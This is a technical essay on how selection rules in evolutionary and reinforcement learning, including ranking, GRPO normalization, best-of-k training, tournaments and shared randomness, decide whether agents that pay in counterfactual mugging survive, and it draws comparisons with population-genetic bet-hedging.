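Evolution strategies often use ranks. These methods perturb a neural network's parameters at random, score each perturbed copy and move the parameters towards the perturbations that did well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, converted returns to ranks before each update. They did this to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to get stuck early in a local optimum. Their method solved a simulated 3D walking task in ten minutes on more than a thousand processors, so ranking is not a general obstacle to learning. Ranking suits tasks in which an extreme score is mostly an accident, but in counterfactual mugging with Nesov's stakes, the extreme score is the only reason to pay.

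*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives a common ranking formula, rank/N − 0.5 for N samples, and notes that it makes the search invariant to any monotonic transformation of fitness. Raising the reward from $110 to $10,000 while leaving the other scores unchanged is such a transformation. The paper also describes an alternative, standardization, which subtracts the population's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. In a very large population, this applies the same linear function to every score, so it preserves the ordering by expected return.

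A third family of methods learns by imitating successful records. Decision Transformer, for example, trains a model to predict the next action from the current state and the total return that followed. The user then gives the model a high target return and takes the action it predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this can fail when the environment is random, because some records have high returns only through luck.

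The paper's simplest test has three actions. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average returns. The policy that generated the training data chose all three equally often. Among records with a return of exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A model that imitates these records perfectly therefore averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions would be the same even in an infinite supply of records.

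Paster and colleagues proposed ESPER, a method that sorts records into clusters so that knowing a record's cluster doesn't help predict the environment's random events. It then labels each record with its cluster's average return and trains the model on those labels. They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions, on three tasks where the best possible expected return is 1.

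| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and the agent had to create a tile of 128 in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful, since its average return in that game is no more than 0.2 elsewhere in the paper. In 2048, training Decision Transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its results, which is what one would expect from the argument about infinite data.

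The effect of such imitation on payers depends on what the records contain. If each record lists a whole policy and its score, the top scores belong to payers whose coin landed heads, so the learner copies paying even where it loses money on average. If the records list states and actions, a learner conditioned on the higher return will refuse to pay, just as agents stop paying when a selection loop scores single actions. ESPER's averaging would help only if it clustered a payer's heads and tails records together, which is difficult because the heads record contains no action to match.

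### Training for the best of several attempts

Some recent work on language models deliberately optimizes the best of several attempts instead of the average score. A programmer with an automatic test suite can sample several programs from a model and keep one that passes, so what matters is the chance that at least one works. This probability is called pass@k, where k is the number of independent attempts. For graded rewards, the counterpart is max@k, the expected value of the highest reward among k attempts.

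In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derived unbiased estimates of both quantities and of their gradients, the directions in which to adjust the model. To estimate max@k from n samples, they weight each sample's reward by the fraction of k-sample subsets in which it is the highest. All samples count equally when k = 1, and only the best one counts when k = n.

They also point out that a larger k makes the best policy more tolerant of risk. In their toy problem, a policy samples numbers around an adjustable mean, and the reward increases as the number rises to 1, then drops to zero beyond it. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1. More samples overshoot, but at least one is more likely to land just short of 1.

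Counterfactual mugging shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each policy plays k times with independent coins and keeps only its best score. A payer ends up with w − c only if every coin lands tails, so its average advantage over a refuser is

[1 − (1−p)^k]B − (1−p)^k c

With the narrow stakes, the advantage is 5 for k = 1, 57.5 for k = 2 and about 109 for k = 8. At k = 8, paying $100 on tails for a reward of $1 on heads would still have a positive advantage, although it loses $49.50 on average. The estimator is unbiased, but the objective it estimates ignores nearly all the losses. This is reasonable for generated programs, where a failed attempt does little harm, but not for an agent that has to pay after every tails.

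In experiments too, training for the best of k attempts can lower accuracy on a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis trained the language model Gemma 2 9B on a set of mathematics problems. Training for k = 1 gave 22.2% correct on a single attempt and 37.1% on the best of eight, while training for k = 8 gave 20.7% and 42.6%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a trade-off can arise. Training for pass@k gives different weights to different prompts, and the change that most improves pass@k across all of them can lower single-attempt accuracy.

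*RSPO* (risk-seeking policy optimization, 2025) gives the weight as k(1−u)^(k−1), where u is the model's success rate on the prompt. For k = 1 the weight is always 1. For k = 10 and a success rate of one half, it is about 0.02, because ten attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives estimates for max@k that also work with samples from an earlier version of the model, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable estimate. These refinements make training for the best of k attempts more efficient, but they don't change its objective back to the expected score.

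### Scaling rewards by the spread of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard way to train language models with rewards. The model answers each prompt several times. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

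The subtraction does no harm if each answer's reward depends only on that answer. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each answer with the mean of the others, which is an unbiased method. They identify the division as the only step that changes the objective.

In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 after the division and the worse one gets −1, because the gap between them cancels. If one answer is a payer policy and the other a refuser, the payer's average result is p − (1−p) = 2p − 1. As in the two-agent tournament, B and c have no effect, and neither policy has an advantage when the coin is fair. Without the division, the payer's average result would be half its expected return, or 2.5 with the narrow stakes and 2,475 with Nesov's.

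Larger groups don't necessarily solve this. In a group of one payer and seven refusers, the payer's result is √7, about 2.65, on heads and −2.65 on tails, whatever the stakes, because the algorithm divides by a spread that comes entirely from the payer's own score. The size of the reward matters only when a group contains several payers whose coins land differently. In a very large group with a fixed share of payers, the standard deviation hardly varies, so the rule approaches a straight line. The problem arises in small groups because the slope b depends on the agent's own coin.

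For right-or-wrong answers, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that, with very large groups, the division makes the algorithm maximize 2 arcsin √u instead of the success rate u. This quantity rises whenever u rises, so the best policy for a single prompt is the same, but the trade-offs between prompts change. One extra percentage point of success counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time as on one that it solves half the time. In practice, groups are often small. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight achieves 93% of the large-group update on the prompt solved half the time but only 54% on the one solved 5% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 1.3. Without the division, the objective is the mean success rate, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives.

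Forecasting resembles counterfactual mugging in that a good forecast can still receive a bad score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards pushes models towards overconfident predictions of random events, while GRPO without this division stays approximately unbiased.

For example, suppose an event has a probability of 80%, one forecast gives it 80% and another gives it 90%. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The 80% forecast has the higher expected reward, −0.500 against −0.545, but the 90% forecast scores slightly higher when the event occurs and much lower when it doesn't. In a group of two, the division turns the overconfident forecast's small advantage into +1 and its large disadvantage into −1, so it averages +0.6. A group of agents that shared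 one flip of the mugging's coin would have the same problem, since a gain of B on heads would count no more than a loss of c on tails.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast real events, omits the division for this reason. According to its analysis, the distortion can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how the rewards are spread under each outcome.

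Even subtracting the mean changes the objective when one answer affects another's reward, as in training that rewards a varied set of answers. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO then counts any benefit to the rest of the group against the answer that provides it. In one test, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of human opinions, with two answers per question. With GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08.

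The ordinary mugging avoids this problem because a payer's reward goes to the payer. Suppose instead that agents come in pairs and the predictor gives the reward on heads to the payer's partner. With the narrow stakes, a payer loses 50 on average and its partner gains 55, a net gain of 5 for the pair. Subtracting the pair's mean reward also counts the partner's gain against the payer, which scores 105 less than its partner. Team-GRPO would credit the payer with the pair's net gain of 5.

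## How many episodes and how many agents

The calculations so far assumed a very large population and one episode per agent. Many loops have few agents, and a loop can run each agent for several episodes. The number of episodes per agent, n, determines how closely an agent's score matches its policy's expected return. The number of agents, N, determines how far chance can shift the population even when the scores favor the better policy. In all the examples below, each agent has its own coin.

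### How often a payer outscores a refuser

A refuser always scores w, so a payer outscores it whenever the payer's gains exceed its losses. With h heads in n flips, this means hB > (n − h)c. At Nesov's stakes, one heads pays for 99 tails with $100 to spare, so in a run of up to 100 episodes the payer needs only one heads. Its chance of getting one is

1 − (1−p)^n

With a fair coin, this is 50% for one episode, 75% for two and 97% for five.

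A rarer reward takes more episodes to appear. If the coin lands heads only 2% of the time, paying still gains an expected 0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = 102 per episode. But after one episode, 98% of payers score below the refusers, and a payer needs 35 episodes before it is more likely than not to score above them.

| Episodes per agent | Nesov's stakes, p = 1/2 | Nesov's stakes, p = 0.02 | Narrow stakes, p = 1/2 |
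|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% | 75% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 62% |
| 35 | nearly 100% | 51% | 63% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 87% | 69% |

At the narrow stakes, five episodes are no better than one. The payer gains 10 for each pair of one heads and one tails, but an extra tails costs 100, which takes ten pairs to recover. For any odd number of episodes up to 19, the payer therefore wins only if most flips land heads, which happens exactly half the time. With an even number of episodes, the payer also wins when heads and tails are equal.

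These percentages replace p in a two-agent tournament. With a fair coin and Nesov's stakes, the tournament favors neither agent if each plays one episode, but it favors payers if each plays two or more. With p = 0.02, it removes payers from the population unless each agent plays at least 35 episodes.

In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg modeled how noise changes the selection pressure of a tournament and described its effect as a delay. That is right if the noise is symmetric, because the better agent still wins more than half of its tournaments. The payer's noise at p = 0.02 is very lopsided, with many small losses and a few huge gains, so selection favors the worse agent when runs are short.

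### Estimating how many episodes are enough

For longer runs, the normal distribution gives a convenient estimate. Let Δ be the payer's expected advantage per episode and σ the standard deviation of its payoff in one episode, which averaging over n episodes reduces to σ/√n. For the mean to lie z standard deviations above zero, the loop needs

n ≈ (zσ/Δ)²

With z = 1.645, the payer outscores a refuser about 95% of the time. At the narrow stakes, σ is 105 and Δ is 5, so n is about 1,200 episodes.

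Small advantages take many episodes to detect because the formula squares the ratio. Lowering the reward from 110 to 105 halves the advantage and raises the requirement to about 4,500 episodes. At Nesov's stakes the formula gives three episodes, which is too few because three flips include at least one heads only 87.5% of the time. Getting above 95% takes five flips. The normal approximation behind the formula is unreliable for so few flips.

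*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that noise puts two candidates in the wrong order. Since a refuser's score has no noise, the limit for the mugging is exp(−nΔ²/2σ²). It applies to any noise whose extreme values are rare enough, including a fair coin. At the narrow stakes, the limit falls below 5% at about 2,600 episodes, a more cautious figure that is roughly twice the normal estimate.

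A loop can spread these episodes over many payers, as long as it combines their results. If it picks the single best agent instead, it discards the other agents' results and keeps only the most extreme one.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose 50 payers compete with 50 gamblers. The payers face counterfactual mugging with a fair coin and Nesov's stakes, and gain 4,950 per episode on average. In each episode, a gambler wins 20,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 3,000, which is an average loss of 700.

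After one episode, the top scorer is a gambler whenever at least one of the 50 gamblers has won, because no payer can score more than 10,000 above the baseline. The probability that at least one gambler wins is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If the loop copies only the top scorer, it almost always chooses the policy that loses money.

Averaging over several episodes reverses the result. After ten episodes per agent, a gambler has the top average only about 5% of the time. After 100, the best gambler typically averages about 900 and the best payer about 6,100. A gambler is expected to win ten of 100 episodes but would need at least 35 wins to match an average payer.

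Other selection rules can select correctly from the same population after a single episode. In a two-agent tournament, a payer beats a gambler 90% of the time. With a baseline of 5,000, proportional selection raises the payer share from 50% to about 70%. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, a paper on genetic algorithms, also reports that the winner depends on the selection rule, especially when individuals differ in how risky their scores are.

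The top gambler's score of 20,000 shows the winner's curse, the upward bias that comes from choosing agents by their scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several measures of its size. One compares the winning estimate with the winner's own true mean, which gives 20,000 − (−700) = 20,700 for the gambler. Another compares it with the best true mean available, which gives 20,000 − 4,950 = 15,050. The difference, 5,650 per episode, is what the loop loses by choosing a gambler over a payer. The first measure is the relevant one for predicting how the chosen agent will perform.

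The curse also affects loops in which every agent has the same policy. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The formula assumes normally distributed noise and a fresh set of tests. Fifty identical payers have no real differences, so h² = 0, and κ is about 2.25. At the narrow stakes with 100 episodes each, σ is 10.5, so the overstatement is about 24. The top-scoring payer would appear to gain about 29 per episode when its true expected gain is 5.

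Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of tasks and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those tasks than on the held-out ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. For rewrites accepted in the first round with 16 tasks, the selection score was too high by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. Its predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

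Most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse. Hu and Tang prove that if all proposals are equally harmful and each round uses fresh tasks, a loop that accepts every apparent improvement gets steadily worse while recording a gain at every change. Counterfactual mugging can produce similar false gains. If the reward is 90 and the cost is 100, paying loses 5 on average with a fair coin. Yet after one episode, a loop that starts with a refuser and accepts any challenger with a higher score will accept a payer half the time, and it will record a gain of 90 when it does.

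### Testing the winners again

A common remedy is to run the leading agents again and judge them by the new scores. After the 50 payers and 50 gamblers have each played one episode, the ten best agents include five lucky gamblers on average, and the rest are payers whose coin landed heads. If each of the ten then plays 100 fresh episodes, the payers will average about 4,950 and the gamblers about −700. This takes 1,100 episodes in total, compared with 10,000 for running all the agents 100 times.

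However, the shortlist has to be long enough that it probably includes a payer, because further testing can't find one otherwise. A shortlist of five consists entirely of gamblers 57% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a shortlist of ten. Testing only the champion for one more episode also helps little. It will probably lose its place, but the next champion will almost certainly be another lucky gambler.

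In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a second test reversed a comparison between two ways of searching for intrinsic reward functions, which are extra signals that guide an agent's training. The two methods were random search and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the highest-ranked ones. During the search, with three random seeds per training task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate 0.610. After a second test of the three finalists from each method, with ten fresh seeds per task, the winning CMA-ES candidate scored 0.596 and the winning random-search candidate 0.632.

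The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists dropped, as the winner's curse predicts, but those of all three random-search finalists rose, which it doesn't predict. The study presents the winner's curse as a post hoc explanation and the different seeds as a competing one.

Re-evaluation makes reports of progress more accurate, but it may not improve the selection of agents. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the original and current instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried choosing a rewrite on half the selection tasks and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting every apparent improvement.

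Re-evaluation can even do harm. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analyzed an algorithm that keeps one parent, mutates it and replaces it if the offspring scores at least as well. The task, LeadingOnes, was to find a string of all ones, and a string's score was the number of ones before its first zero. Noise sometimes flipped bits just before scoring. If the algorithm scored the parent again in every round, it could solve the task in a reasonable time only when noise was extremely rare, and the noise rate it could tolerate shrank almost as fast as one over the square of the string's length. If it kept the parent's first score, it could tolerate a constant noise rate as strings grew longer.

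They explain that the algorithm can overcome a score that is too high by finding a string whose true score is at least as high. On LeadingOnes, mutation can usually find such a string easily, since the false score is the true score of a slightly different string. But no policy in the population has an expected return near a gambler's lucky 20,000, so if the loop stored that score permanently, no payer could displace the gambler.

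### Chance in small populations

More episodes make each agent's score more accurate, but the policy with the higher score can still disappear by chance. A loop that copies agents with probabilities proportional to fitness may draw few payers. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, call this kind of drift selection noise and treat it as an important characteristic of a selection method.

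If a random change turns one refuser into a payer and no further changes occur, the population will eventually consist entirely of payers or entirely of refusers. The probability that a policy takes over the population is its fixation probability. If payers and refusers were equally fit, each of the N agents would have the same chance of being the ancestor of the whole later population, so a single payer's fixation probability would be 1/N.

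At the narrow stakes with a baseline of 1,000, payers have an advantage s of 0.5%. In the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in which a whole generation is replaced by randomly drawn copies, a single payer's fixation probability is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

| Agents (N) | One payer, no advantage | One payer, 0.5% advantage | Half payers, 0.5% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 51% |
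| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.3% |

With 100 agents, the advantage raises a single payer's chance of taking over the population from 1% to 1.6%. With 1,000 agents, it raises the chance from 0.1% to about 1%. At either size, paying usually has to arise many times before it takes over. Population size matters much more if half the agents are payers at the start. The payers then win close to half the time with ten agents and almost always with 1,000.

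These figures treat the advantage as a steady 0.5%, but each payer's score depends on its coin. At Nesov's stakes and the same baseline, a policy that always scored the payers' average of 5,950 would spread from a single agent to take over a very large population about 99.7% of the time. A policy of paying, which scores either 11,000 or 900, would do so only about 74% of the time. It is most likely to die out in the first few generations, when there are too few payers for their luck to average out.

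Shpak and Proulx (2006) likewise argue that average growth rate alone does not predict the probability of fixation among organisms that differ in the variance of their offspring numbers.

### Gillespie's correction for variance

A varying score also slightly lowers the payers' expected growth. For variation within a generation, Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, gives Gillespie's 1974 correction as

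effective fitness = mean − variance/N

In a follow-up paper, *Natural Selection for within-Generation Variance in Offspring Number II. Discrete Haploid Models*, Gillespie (1975) found that the correction did not depend on the model's sampling scheme.

At the narrow stakes, payers' scores divided by the baseline of 1,000 have a mean of 1.005 and a variance of 0.105², or about 0.011. Refusers always score 1. The payers' advantage therefore disappears only if 0.011/N exceeds 0.005, which means N is below about 2.2. With 100 agents, the correction lowers the advantage from 0.5% to 0.49%.

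A direct calculation confirms this. Suppose the population is one payer and one refuser, and the loop draws each new agent in proportion to score. The payer's chance of being drawn is 1,110/2,110, or 52.61%, on heads and 900/1,900, or 47.37%, on tails. The average is 49.99%, slightly less than half, although the payer has the higher expected score. When the payer wins, its higher score also raises the total that the loop divides by, so a win raises its chance by less than a loss lowers it. With one payer and two refusers, the payer's average chance is 33.36%, slightly more than a third, so selection favors the payer again.

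A lower baseline makes the correction more important. If w is 100, a payer scores 0 on tails and 210 on heads, and Gillespie's formula gives a break-even population of about 22. An exact calculation for a lone payer also gives 22. The payer's expected share of the next generation falls in smaller populations and rises in larger ones.

The formula is an approximation for average offspring numbers close to one, and it fails at Nesov's stakes. With a baseline of 1,000, it predicts that payers become less common in populations of up to five. In fact, a payer paired with one refuser has an average chance of almost 70% of being drawn.

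In *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, Lehmann and Balloux (2007) suggest that biologists largely ignored Gillespie's result because they generally assume that natural populations are large. Software populations can be tiny. CMA-ES, for instance, defaults to 15 candidates per generation on a problem with 40 parameters. The division by N also assumes that agents' luck is independent, so that it averages out within a generation. A larger N does not reduce variation that affects the whole generation at once.

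### Dividing a fixed budget

A loop limited to 1,000 episodes per generation can run 1,000 agents once each, ten agents 100 times each, or something in between. The best choice depends on the selection rule. The table compares three divisions at the narrow stakes, with payers making up half of the starting population.

| Agents × episodes | Proportional selection: payers take over | Two-agent tournament: payer beats refuser |
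|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 100 × 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 10 × 100 | 51% | 69% |

Proportional selection works best with as many agents as possible. Repeating episodes makes individual scores more accurate but leaves payers' expected advantage at 0.5%, and drift is stronger with fewer agents. Tournament selection gives payers no advantage when each agent plays only one episode, so using 1,000 agents doesn't help.

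Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, call repeated testing explicit averaging. A large population provides implicit averaging, because similar agents' good and bad luck offset each other. Their survey cites a proof that noise does not affect proportional selection in an infinite population. It reports conflicting results on whether a finite budget should go to more agents or more tests. A larger population was better in one study of a genetic algorithm, while more tests per candidate were better in an analysis of an evolution strategy on a simple smooth problem. When the evolution strategy also averaged several parents to produce each offspring, a larger parent population was better.

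The case for using inaccurate scores that take little compute goes back at least to Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*. They showed that less accurate evaluations sometimes make a search more efficient, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images.

In 1996 Miller and Goldberg derived a formula for the best number of tests per candidate. Yu, Goldberg and Sastry, in *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*, state it as

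n = √(α/β) × σₙ/σ_f

where α is the fixed cost of producing and handling a candidate, β is the cost of one test, σₙ is the noise in one test and σ_f is the spread of true fitness in the population. The same formula follows if both the required population and the number of generations grow with the standard deviation of the measured scores. The total cost is then proportional to (α + βn)(σ_f² + σₙ²/n), which is lowest at this value of n.

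At the narrow stakes, when half the agents are payers, true fitness has a spread of 2.5 and the noise, averaged over payers and refusers, is about 74. If handling an agent takes as many resources as running one episode, the formula gives about 30 episodes per agent. If it takes 100 times as many, as it might if each agent needs lengthy training, the number rises to about 300. If it takes none, one episode per agent is best. At Nesov's stakes, one or two episodes per agent are enough when handling an agent and running an episode take equal resources.

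A payer outscores a refuser only 57% of the time after 30 episodes, and raising that to 95% takes 1,200 episodes. The loop can use such weak evidence because it combines results from many agents over many generations, but it is an inefficient way to compare two known policies. Proportional selection takes 441 generations to raise the payer share from 50% to 90%, which is 441,000 episodes at 1,000 per generation. Running one payer for 1,200 episodes would usually identify the better policy. Using this many episodes makes more sense when the loop also has to discover the policies.

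Yu and colleagues caution that inaccurate scores may save effort only because the population is larger than it needs to be. They studied a problem in which a candidate's score is the number of ones in a bit string and a partial test reads only some of the bits. Partial tests gave no speed-up when they sized the population to suit the noise, but did save effort when they fixed it at 500, which was more than the problem needed.

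Testing each candidate more times can hurt, even leaving aside the extra computation per candidate. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) analyzed a one-parent algorithm on a noisy version of LeadingOnes. As the number of tests per candidate grew, the running time fell from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem, then became exponential again. They also constructed examples in which no fixed number of tests worked but a larger population did, and one in which both methods failed but varying the number of tests worked.

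Population size has a similar optimum. In simulations for *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026), strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude, while large populations nearly eliminated the slowdown. The best population size was larger when the noise was stronger.

Wang and Lu add the number of generations to the trade-off. Under a fixed total budget, testing every candidate ten times instead of once leaves a tenth as many generations. They argue that this is often a bad exchange, because the true differences between candidates near the cutoff are small, so ranking them reliably takes the most tests.

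The alternative method tests each candidate about once. It then estimates how the ranking might have differed with different noise and gives each candidate its average weight over those possible rankings. A preliminary check switches to ordinary CMA-ES when the rankings look stable. Across 1,350 benchmark problems and 300 runs on six other tasks, the method won 86% of comparisons with CMA-ES when CMA-ES tested every candidate ten times, and 79% when it tested them five times. Against ordinary CMA-ES with a single test, the method won only 54%, and it lost more often than it won on four of the six other tasks. Most of its advantage over repeated testing therefore seems to come from having more generations.

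For counterfactual mugging, averaging over possible rankings would not be enough to make selection follow expected return. Averaging reduces the noise in each update but is designed to leave the update's average unchanged, and that average still depends on ranks. With linear ranking, a fair coin and one episode per agent, the comparison favors neither policy, and more generations would only repeat it.

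## Independent coins and shared coins

If a loop flips one coin per generation and applies it to every agent, a larger population no longer makes the result more reliable. Every payer beats every refuser after heads and loses to every refuser after tails, whether the loop runs ten agents or a million.

At the narrow stakes, separate coins reduce the standard deviation of a thousand payers' average score from 105 to about 3.3. If the payers share a coin, they all get the same score, and the standard deviation stays at 105. If ten coins each cover a hundred payers, it is 105/√10, or about 33, and adding more payers to each group doesn't reduce it, because only independent flips average out. More episodes do reduce it if each has a new flip, so ten shared flips per generation also bring it down to about 33.

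Selection rules that use only the order of scores can eliminate payers after a few shared flips. In a two-agent tournament, a payer wins after tails only if both agents are payers, so in a very large population the payer share falls from x to x². After heads it rises to 1 − (1−x)². From a 50% start, three tails in a row leave payers with 1/256 of the population, or about four agents in a thousand, and a fourth tails would probably remove them. With a fair coin the two changes average to zero, as they did with independent coins, but with a shared coin each run soon ends with a single policy. Half of the runs that start with equal numbers end with only payers, whatever the stakes. Truncation can eliminate payers even faster. If 20% of the population pays and the top 80% survives, one tails removes every payer.

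### Growth with one coin per generation

Proportional selection reacts more gently, so its long-run direction is easier to work out. After heads, the ratio of payers to refusers grows by a factor of 1 + B/w. After tails, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − c/w. A run with h heads and t tails therefore multiplies the starting ratio by

(1 + B/w)^h × (1 − c/w)^t

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many generations the fraction of heads approaches p, so the average change per generation in the logarithm of the ratio approaches

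p ln(1 + B/w) + (1−p) ln(1 − c/w)

Payers spread in the long run only if this is positive. With independent coins and a very large population, the ratio is instead multiplied in every generation by the average factor, 1 + (pB − (1−p)c)/w.

At the narrow stakes, the two factors are 1.11 and 0.9, and their product is 0.999. One heads and one tails therefore shrink the ratio by 0.1%, so payers become rarer even though their expected gain is 5. With independent coins, two generations would raise the ratio by 1%.

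This decline doesn't show in an average over many runs. After 1,000 generations, the average ratio across runs is 147 times its starting value, the same as with independent coins. But a typical run, with 500 heads and 500 tails, ends with the ratio at 61% of its starting value. The average is high because a few runs with many more heads than tails end with very large ratios.

The decline is also slow compared with the noise. Payers grow from 50% to 90% of the population in 441 generations with independent coins. After the same number of generations with a shared coin, about two thirds of runs have a payer share between 8% and 88%. The table gives the approximate probability that payers eventually take over a finite population if they start as half of it, using the Wright–Fisher model with a baseline of 1,000.

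| Agents (N) | Separate coins | One shared coin per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 62% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 30% |

With a shared coin, payers do slightly worse in a larger population, because the outcome depends less on which agents the loop happens to copy, and the coin's small effect against payers has more time to add up.

The baseline matters more here than it did with independent coins, where it changed only the speed of selection. With a fair coin and B larger than c, payers spread under a shared coin only if

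w > Bc/(B − c)

At the narrow stakes, this means a baseline above 1,100. With a baseline of 1,000, the reward would have to exceed about 111. At Nesov's stakes, a baseline of 1,000 is more than enough, since the factors are 11 and 0.9. The result reverses only for w below about 101, where a payer that gets tails loses nearly everything. If w is exactly 100, the first tails wipes out all the payers, however many there are.

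Gillespie (1973), in *Natural selection with varying selection coefficients*, proved the general result that selection favors the type with the larger geometric mean fitness when two types in an infinite population have fitnesses that vary at random from one generation to the next. The geometric mean is the constant factor that would give the same growth over many generations. He pointed out that selection can therefore lower a population's mean fitness. At the narrow stakes, for example, refusers tend to replace a population of payers even though refusers have a lower expected score. Gillespie also found that a correlation between the two types' fitnesses affects how quickly one comes to dominate, but not which one does.

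### Bet-hedging

Refusing at the narrow stakes is bet-hedging, the biologists' term for giving up some average fitness to make fitness less variable. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrate it with an annual plant in a place where wet and dry years are equally common and every plant experiences the same weather. One genotype suits dry years, one suits wet years and one does equally well in both. A fourth produces seeds of which 44% grow into dry-year plants and the rest into wet-year plants.

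| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest average fitness but can replace either specialist. It is a conservative bet-hedger, like the refuser. The mixed genotype is a diversified bet-hedger and replaces the generalist and both specialists.

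Counterfactual mugging has a diversified strategy too. Suppose a type's offspring become payers with probability m and refusers otherwise, and the predictor reads each agent's own disposition. Relative to refusers, this type grows by a factor of 1 + mB/w after a shared heads and 1 − mc/w after a shared tails. At the narrow stakes, its long-run growth is highest when m is 5/11, or about 45%. The factors are then 1.05 and 0.955, so the type gains about 0.11% per generation on refusers, while the type that always pays loses 0.05%. At Nesov's stakes with a baseline of 101, a type with m = 1/2 grows about fivefold per generation, while a type that always pays shrinks in the long run. This works only if the loop copies the type and each offspring draws its disposition afresh. If offspring inherit their parent's disposition, selection again compares pure payers with pure refusers.

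The best value of m follows the rule John Kelly worked out in the 1950s for what fraction of wealth to stake in repeated favorable bets. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) connects Kelly's gambler to biological populations and notes that rare events contribute disproportionately to the arithmetic mean. It also cites field evidence that desert annuals hedge against bad years by leaving some seeds ungerminated. In 22 years of data from Arizona, Venable found that the more susceptible a species was to environmental variation, the smaller the fraction of its seeds that germinated in a given year.

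Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, use a similar model to explain some apparently irrational choices in people and animals. In their example, action *a* produces three offspring in good conditions, which occur 60% of the time, and none in bad conditions. Action *b* does the reverse. An individual that always chooses *a* has the most offspring on average, 1.8, but a population that always chooses *a* dies out the first time conditions are bad. The fastest-growing type chooses *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time, with a long-run growth factor of about 1.53. Psychologists have often seen people match probabilities this way when they guess the results of a biased coin, although always guessing the more likely side would win more often.

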